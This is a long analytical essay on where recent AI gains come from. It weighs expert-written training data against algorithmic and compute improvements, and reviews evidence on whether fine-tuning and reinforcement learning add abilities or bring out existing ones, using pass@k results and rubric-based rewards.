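Millidge also thinks that few purely algorithmic changes since Llama 2 have mattered much. In his view, the biggest was the move to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and even this depends on good tasks and a starting model good enough to succeed at them sometimes. He again attributes the starting model's ability largely to data.

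Millidge says that when a model improves on a test, we should think of the billions of dollars that developers spend on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions, answers and reasoning for exactly the abilities being tested. He calls this work a large-scale reprise of expert systems. Engineers built those systems in the 1970s and 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into explicit rules. A program for diagnosing infections might contain hundreds of these rules. Specialists now supply worked examples instead, and training encodes the patterns in the model's weights.

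Millidge also means the comparison as a criticism. He argues that if developers need so much carefully made material, their models still lack the "critical core of learning" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require. Covering every human skill by hand would be slow and enormously expensive, and he doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. But the comparison is limited, because an expert system could only apply the rules its engineers had written, while a model trained on the lawyer's memo may also do better on agreements she never saw. The comparison doesn't show how far such gains spread.

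Millidge's argument also does not establish the second view, because his definition of "data" includes filtered web pages and text generated by larger models. His Qwen3 example rests mostly on synthetic data. Even if he is right about data, it remains unclear how much the experts contributed.

### Why experts in particular

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives a reason machine-made data would not be enough. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data. The data are the model's own successful attempts, so the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

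A calculation shows how much depends on that condition. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1% and 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%, so the model nearly always gets something to learn from. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance is 0.05%, and the model would fail almost every task in the set without learning anything. Demonstrations that raise $p$ from one in a million to 1% may therefore help training far more than they help ordinary use, where a 1% success rate is still useless.

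Patel thinks developers therefore need expert examples in every field they care about. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements from the data companies Mercor and Surge AI for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic merger reviews. The advertisements show that somebody is paying for very specific work, but not how much that work improves a model.

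As further evidence, Patel notes that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to a report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Competitors can copy a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, a technique called distillation, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. Patel reasons that catching up would take longer if tricks were driving progress. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* makes a similar argument and calls distillation "the great equalizer".

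The argument is suggestive, but the answers a competitor copies result from the whole training process, including the algorithms and the compute. The speed of copying shows that a strong model's answers are good training data, but not that human experts made the model strong.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* also tries to explain why models are good at some things and poor at others. Programming leaves many public records, including 28 million public repositories and 500 million merged code changes a year on GitHub, often with the discussion attached. Scientists publish papers, but these usually omit the failed experiments and the arguments about what to try next. The essay claims there are "no notable signs of generalization" beyond tasks for which models have data. That seems too strong, because a reader who replied to Millidge pointed out that Claude was getting better at Pokémon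 without having trained on the game.

### Testing data against recipes

Millidge suggested settling how much data matters by training old and new model recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, and seeing where the gains come from. He strongly expected them to come mainly from the data. In September 2026 Patel published an experiment of roughly this kind, covering 2019 to 2025.

For each year, the researchers chose a public model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. The collections ran from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and was filtered by software trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The researchers then trained models from scratch using combinations of these recipes and collections.

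They compared the models on OLMES, a group of ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They could not use next-token loss, because each collection contains different text and some text is easier to predict. For each new recipe or collection, they found the least compute it needed to match a reference score, and divided the reference model's compute by that amount.

At the largest budget, six years of data improvements made training 12.0 times as efficient, or about 1.51 times a year, and recipe improvements made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 1.24 times a year. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and data, adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the researchers concluded that the gains were mostly independent. But the combined gain was smaller than the product of the two. The 2025 recipe and data together gave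 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, compared with 12.0 × 3.7 = 44.

This supports Millidge's broad claim, but only under narrow conditions. The models were tiny, and the largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3 needed in 2020. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal, whereas a large model may be able to absorb a lot of poor text without much harm. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Many recipe changes were also designed to make large training runs possible, and that benefit doesn't show up in small experiments. The ratio at the frontier could therefore be smaller than the measured 3.24 to 1, or even reversed.

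The experiment also covered only pre-training, while the researchers say that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. It did not study synthetic data or data that experts make, and most of its collections are different selections from Common Crawl. In the earlier example, the experiment can detect the benefit of choosing the lawyer's old article on liability clauses over a page of spam, but not the benefit of her memo, rubric or tasks.

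The 12.0 figure shows pre-training improving because developers selected better text from what people had already written, so it doesn't estimate what paid expertise adds. Someone who holds the first view could even cite it as support.

### Two other readings of the record

Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) gives a best guess that all software improvements together, in data and algorithms, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of ten a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about a million in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which puzzles Ho because the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain.

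Ho, citing Millidge, thinks better data explains much of the gap, but he finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. This reduction did not come directly from experts, and part of it exists only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

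His other explanation is that a few inventions help more as training runs grow. In an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ calculations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. A developer who only scaled up the same Transformer would therefore appear to be making rapid algorithmic progress. But this extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, and Ho is not convinced that either explanation accounts for the numbers. He leans toward data as the explanation for the most recent year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

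The inventions Gundlach measured left only about a factor of three unexplained, but that remainder is not an estimate of what data contributed. His paper measured next-token loss, and the relation between loss and performance on useful tasks is poorly understood. Readers first took the remainder as evidence about data, and one of his co-authors corrected this in the discussion of Millidge's essay.

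In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and data. He lists paid expert data among the other sources of progress, along with synthetic data, longer context, hardware-specific tuning, and changes such as RLHF that are hard to express as efficiency gains. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model.

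He checks his estimate against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down as

$$6 \text{ (hardware)} \times 5 \text{ (algorithms)} \times 2.5 \text{ (tuning)} \times 8 \text{ (data)} = 600$$

The 8 is a guess chosen to make the product come out right. It also refers to a curated collection of educational web pages, so neither it nor the experiment Patel published covers the work of experts on contract. For that work, Byrnes reasons from spending that better data must almost certainly be improving the best models, or companies would not pay billions for it. The spending is fair evidence that developers expect a benefit, but they would also pay for reliability, a better format, or higher scores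 on well-known tests.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that a whole industry builds RL environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as people do, building them in beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not near. He is puzzled by people who expect AGI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about this kind of training.

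Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, her task next week will be different, and nobody will build a training pipeline for each task. In his view, an employee is valuable because she can learn such tasks from a few remarks.

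One reply is that teaching a skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it. Suppose building a skill in costs $F$, learning it on the job costs $c$ each time, and $n$ customers need it. Building it in is cheaper whenever

$$F < n\,c$$

If tasks for marking up contracts in Word cost $2 million, and a model able to learn the skill on the job would need $20 of computation at each firm, the developer should build the skill in once the number of firms that need it, $n$, exceeds 100,000. Only the lawyer's firm uses the checklist of dangerous definitions, so $n$ is 1 and building it in makes no sense.

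Patel anticipated this reply and accepts it for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. By June 2026 he was making the economic point more strongly himself, arguing that a model can use what it learns in training across billions of sessions, so developers can justify being "ludicrously inefficient". I think this weakens the first half of the dilemma, because even a model that learned like a person might come with the common skills built in. The purchases are therefore poor evidence about how soon such a model will exist.

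The second half also has critics. The reader who mentioned Pokémon described a pipeline in which developers find a valuable skill that models lack, build data and environments for it, and add them to the next training run. This might automate most jobs within a decade or so without ever producing a model that learns as efficiently as a person. It would also go faster if models began to generalise better or to do the pipeline's work themselves. The reader was unsure which picture was right, and wanted to know what it would cost to do for every major occupation what has been done for mathematics and programming.

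Others expect current methods to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that a developer who only wanted to automate research would not need to teach models to make consultants' slides. But Forethought, a research organisation, concludes in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a lack of data would slow such a process but not stop it.

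Patel restated his doubts in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). He says developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce problem-solving skills that carry over to everything else. But a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. Fixing a program meets both conditions, while winning a court case meets neither very well, since it may take years and nobody can rerun the same trial with a different opening speech. He calls it an open empirical question whether training on the first kind of task will carry over to the second.

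### Human labels as a starting aid

David Silver, who led the work on Go-playing programs at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, think that AI models will come to learn more from the consequences of their own actions than from people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that human data gave language models their breadth but argue that it can't take them much further. One reason is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Another is that human data doesn't contain what people haven't yet discovered, such as proofs of theorems that nobody has proved.

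In RLHF, an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and say that it usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. They want grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action. An educational assistant could learn from exam results, and a system that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

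People can still provide such signals by reporting consequences. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was good is doing this, whereas an expert who judges the recipe by reading it is prejudging. The lawyer also prejudges when she picks review B over review A. If a client suffers a data breach three years later and recovers its losses, that outcome provides a grounded reward, though a very slow one.

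A single measured quantity would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a system with two levels. A reward network with weights $\psi$ combines signals from the environment according to what the user wants. The agent learns to maximise that reward, and users' satisfaction then adjusts the network. In symbols, where $\pi$ is the agent's way of acting and $U$ is the satisfaction that users report,

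$$\max_{\psi} \; U(\pi_\psi), \qquad \pi_\psi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_\psi\big]$$

For a user who wants to get fitter, $r_\psi$ might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If she says she is exhausted, the outer level changes the mixture. This way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning that involves no human.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, is their main evidence that this can work. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more using software that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model learned to reason through reinforcement learning without step-by-step instruction.

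Both examples come from areas with reliable checks. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type mastered games and simulators but failed to extend to open-ended problems, which is why the field turned to human data. They predict that such systems will now succeed on those problems because agents can act through ordinary software and the world is full of measurable signals. But many measurable signals, such as likes and sales, are poor guides to whether an answer was good. They also admit that systems that learn on their own over long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene and could be harder to interpret.

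Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that goes further than the essay. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company uses no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, so it has an interest in the approach. AlphaProof, by contrast, began with human proofs, so its success is better evidence for starting with human data than for doing without it.

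### Where the views part

People disagree about whether fine-tuning adds abilities partly because they disagree about where elicitation ends and teaching begins. Demonstrations that raise a model's success rate from one attempt in a million to one in a hundred could count as either. Pass@k studies are an attempt to replace this argument with a measurement. They count a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds.

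Patel thinks expert work is the scarce input, while Ho gives at least as much weight to filtering, distillation and scale. This question is harder to settle because none of the estimates above varied the amount of expert-made data. A direct test would be to train the same large model with and without that data, then compare the two versions on tasks the experts had covered and tasks they had not. The uncovered tasks are needed to distinguish a broad gain in ability from improvement only on the kinds of tasks the experts covered.

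Silver and Sutton disagree with Patel about whether machine signals are enough on their own. They see no shortage of signals in the world, but he doubts that a model can learn from signals that arrive once, after months, with no chance to try again. Experts may also still be needed for work other than labelling answers, because somebody has to build the environment and decide what its checker rewards. If the lawyer moves from comparing reviews to designing tasks, developers still depend on her judgment even though they have replaced her labels.

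Demonstrations are the first kind of human input to stop helping once a model passes human level, because nobody can write an answer better than their own best. Comparisons may help for longer, because judging an answer is easier than writing one. But a lawyer might reject a clause whose advantage would only appear in court years later, and a model trained on her choices would learn to avoid such clauses.

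## Whether fine-tuning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A higher average test score doesn't show whether fine-tuning has made new problems solvable. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of 100 problems before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. It may have always solved the same 30 problems before and always solve the same 60 now, in which case 30 problems have become solvable. Or it may have solved each problem three times in ten before and six times in ten now. In that case, no problems have become solvable, because ten attempts at any of them before fine-tuning would already have given at least one correct answer 97% of the time.

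*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) classifies post-training by whether it enlarges the set of behaviours a model can reach or mainly makes reachable behaviours more likely. Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do either. A good enough demonstration can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model may only amplify what the model already does.

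Whether a model can produce a given answer also depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct review of the lawyer's agreement, along with every possible wrong one. A usable test therefore has to set a number of attempts, and the result may change with that number.

### The case for elicitation

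Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the superficial alignment hypothesis its usual wording in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit creative-writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The requests varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

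LIMA and other models then answered 300 new requests, and crowd workers compared the answers. They preferred LIMA's answer or called it a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Some details make the result less striking. GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA outright. LIMA's examples were few but long, totalling about 750,000 tokens, which is more text than InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations. Many of the requests were for travel plans, alternate history and the like, where many answers are acceptable and style matters a lot.

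In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) put example answers in the base model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. They also compared the tokens that base and fine-tuned models choose. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), they found that fine-tuning mainly shifted stylistic tokens. That fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, but a rare token change can matter a great deal. Two reviews of the lawyer's agreement could share most of their words even if only one reviewer looked up "Losses" in clause 1.

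OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams and found almost the same average score. Because RLHF in that period mostly trained models toward answers people liked, the comparison is weak evidence about later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis mostly on tasks with right answers. The work took place at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more of it helps. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of one task at a time. The tasks included school mathematics, programming and questions that require linking two facts. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$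 roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but it did not level off after a few hundred examples as the hypothesis would suggest.

The type of example also mattered. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24%. GPT-4o apparently gave more weight to conversational polish than to correctness, which is a good reason not to treat LIMA's original comparisons as evidence about ability.

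Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Format errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough, at least for tasks like these. It doesn't establish that the extra examples taught the models anything new, because nobody checked how often the base models would have solved the same problems with more attempts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to vague terms, since the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Instead of asking whether a model has an ability, it proposes measuring the length of the program needed to reach a given score with the model's help. After post-training, much shorter programs were enough to reach the same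 strong performance.

### New facts and borrowed answers

Facts are a cleaner case, because the base model's training text can't include an event that happened after pre-training. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for the Llama 3 model, and wrote two questions about each. For one event, they asked which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus) and who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

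Fine-tuning the base model on the direct questions and their answers raised its accuracy on them from 8% to 65%, a gain that is mostly memorisation. On the linked questions, it reached only 37%. A version that had first learned to reason in steps, from examples without any of the new facts, reached 81% on the direct questions and 55% on the linked ones. With the event in its prompt instead of its training data, that version scored 86% and 71%. Fine-tuning added the facts. It also improved the model's use of them, but it is unclear whether the reasoning examples taught the model to combine facts or only made it do so more often.

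Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it more likely to make false claims. Invented details about the events also remained a major source of error in the news experiment.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a style without the ability behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the resulting models highly, but the models hardly improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

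### Many attempts instead of one

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1 - (1-p)^k$ for a problem that a model solves with probability $p$. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If training raises pass@1 from 2% to 80%, pass@256 can rise by only 0.6 points. A large gain at one attempt that disappears at 256 suggests that training brought out an existing ability. If the gain is still there at 256, the model can probably solve problems that it previously could not solve, or solved extremely rarely.

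Since $p$ is unknown, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores each answer. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after such training, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 other problems from that collection and on a separate set, MATH500.

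| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The RL-trained model scored far higher than its base model when each had one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts per problem on Omni-MATH, the base model scored higher, and its lead grew from 0.8 points to 5.2 as RL training continued. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23. A different RL-trained version of it solved 19, all among those 23.

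A correct answer among hundreds of attempts could be a lucky guess. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Luck is even less likely in programming, where the answer has to pass a set of tests. However, a solution judged valid may still contain errors. In one that the paper prints as correct, for a problem about townspeople who own rings, golf clubs and garden spades, the base model adds four numbers and gets a total that is 100 too low. It then subtracts an amount that is also 100 too low, so the errors cancel and it gets the right answer, 73.

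*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model got them wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers instead sampled its answers at random, still before reinforcement learning, 23.5% were correct, and the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts.

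The training is still useful because a user normally gets one answer, and nobody can pick the right answer out of 256 without a reliable way to check them.

Yue and colleagues got a different result from imitation when they tested a Qwen model trained on long reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested. The training examples included the steps leading to each answer, unlike the ordinary ChatGPT answers used to train Gudibande's imitation models. Demonstrations can apparently extend a model's abilities if they include reasoning it lacks. Because a model wrote these demonstrations, the experiment is only indirect evidence about demonstrations by people.

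### Longer training and controlled experiments

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 study from NVIDIA, claims that it does. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL as finding that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

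*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related NVIDIA report, describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training goes on, the penalty for drifting from the reference model comes to dominate and the model changes less and less, so the researchers replaced the reference model several times with a recent copy of the model being trained. The report gives average gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles.

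These gains are weaker evidence for new ability than their size suggests. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from correct formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags, even on easy problems. In several harder categories of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The starting model had learned by imitating R1, and the report doesn't compare the two models at large $k$. Later, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledged that gains shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse.

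The two sides may mostly be describing different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a tiny model from scratch so they knew all of its training data. They pre-trained it on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 never did. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the model's range.

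Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the model saw a second type of story problem during pre-training. When simple examples of that type made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills did transfer, even to problems with 20 operations. They advise developers to choose tasks that a model fails in one attempt but solves when given many, and to update the selection as the model improves.

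Patel's point that reinforcement learning needs some initial success also has a formal version. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that the common algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes getting around this with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, and claims that this can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

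### Long agentic tasks

Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in one go. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested an agent with a search tool on questions such as "What nationality is this film's director?", where it must identify the director before looking up the nationality. Each model got 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with at most five rounds of search per attempt.

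The starting model solved 77 questions, a version trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved 81, and a version fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations solved 73. The RL-trained version scored 33.5% on single attempts, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%. It overtook the starting model at around four attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found.

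Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the agent could do, but the difference is small. The trained version solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. The researchers themselves describe the mechanism as "reweighting" strategies that the model already had.

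Their comparison with demonstrations is better supported, since the RL-trained version solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned version solved. But the researchers built the demonstrations from the dataset's annotations and didn't ask skilled searchers to do the task. Training on these demonstrations also cut the average number of distinct search sequences per question from 40 to 15. The result is therefore stronger evidence against training on narrow demonstrations than against training on expert ones.

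*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that most findings about training agents come from short tasks, while real jobs can take dozens of tool calls. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reinforcement learning has left the limits of base models "largely unbreached", partly because rewards are rare and there are so many possible actions. Developers typically fine-tune an agent on demonstrations first to raise its initial success rate, according to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026). None of these studies measures pass@k before and after training on tasks that take a person hours. For such tasks, there is good evidence that an agent needs some initial success to learn from, but it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning takes it beyond the base model's abilities.

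The distinction between adding abilities and bringing out existing ones may weaken as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.0027% of the time, and its chance of finishing at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is only 0.7%. If training raises the rate per step to 99%, the agent will finish 37% of the time. The agent has only become more reliable at each step, but on a pass@256 test of the whole task the improvement would look like a new ability. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the effect would be less extreme.

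### When the base model almost never succeeds

Suppose a base model writes a review that catches the exclusion in clause 1 once in a million attempts. The lawyer would need about 693,000 reviews for an even chance of getting a good one. At five minutes per review, checking them would take her about 30 years of full-time work. If demonstrations raise the success rate to 50%, her client has no reason to care whether they added the ability or brought it out. The demonstrations are just as valuable if the change is called elicitation, because the model would have been useless for the job without them.

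How often a model already succeeds at a task still matters to a developer deciding what to buy. As Patel's argument for expert examples implies, reinforcement learning can build on one success in a hundred attempts but hardly on one in a million.

Whether fine-tuning adds a skill or brings out an existing one may also affect how far the gains spread. If the model already knows how to trace a definition through a contract but rarely starts doing so, a few examples might also improve its reviews of leases and loans. If it lacks the skill, the gains will probably come more slowly and be more confined to tasks like the examples. Pass@k on the original task can't settle this. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats it as one measure of whether a model can reach complete solutions, but warns that it is not a perfect measure of the model's reasoning.

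A rare success may also consist of parts that are much less rare. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a study of hard competition problems, describes reinforcement learning's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make. Suppose the lawyer's review depends on three independent decisions: reading the definitions first, tracing "Losses" to clause 14, and comparing the result with the client's main risk. If the model makes each decision 1% of the time, it will make all three about once in a million attempts. A check on the finished review would reward only that one attempt, but a rubric with separate points for each decision would let training reinforce each one about once in a hundred attempts.

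## How experts' tasks, rubrics and environments train current models

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers took hold first in mathematics and programming, because a program can check a sum or run tests on code. No program can check whether a contract review would protect the client, so developers who wanted to train models the same way in law, medicine or office work needed something to replace the automatic check.

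With a rubric, a grader model can apply the lawyer's criteria directly to as many reviews as the developer likes. The alternative is to train a reward model on preference comparisons, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

Companies that sell human data have changed their products accordingly. In Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026), Alex Ratner, who runs the data company Snorkel AI, says developers are moving past simple labelling to harder material, for which experts create scenarios, tasks and grading rubrics. Ratner's company sells such material, but Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, found the same shift. Mercor, Surge AI and other companies that used to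 sell mainly labelled data now sell RL environments too.

### From rubric to reward

Suppose the lawyer writes three criteria for reviews of the supply agreement. A review earns 5 points for noticing that clause 1 excludes data breaches from "Losses", 3 for workable replacement wording and 2 for putting the most serious problem first. One of the model's reviews finds the exclusion and puts it first, but offers no new wording. Gunjal and colleagues divide the points earned by the points available:

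$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j} = \frac{5 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 1}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.7$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the review meets it and 0 otherwise. The division keeps rewards comparable between tasks with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known correct one, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

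The model in training writes several reviews of the same agreement. A grader model, rather than the lawyer, receives the request, her criteria and each review, and decides which criteria the review meets. Suppose four reviews score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of 0.4. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, compares each score with the group's average, whereas PPO would use a separate estimate. In its simplest form, GRPO makes the best review more likely in proportion to the 0.3 by which it beat the average, and each of the two worst less likely in proportion to the 0.2 by which it fell short. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them.

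Grading by a model is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on about 320 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. Over five passes, the model being trained made roughly 12,800 attempts. The grader made about 95,000 judgments, each on a single criterion, for about $12 in total. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third and then declined, so further passes over the same prompts did not help.

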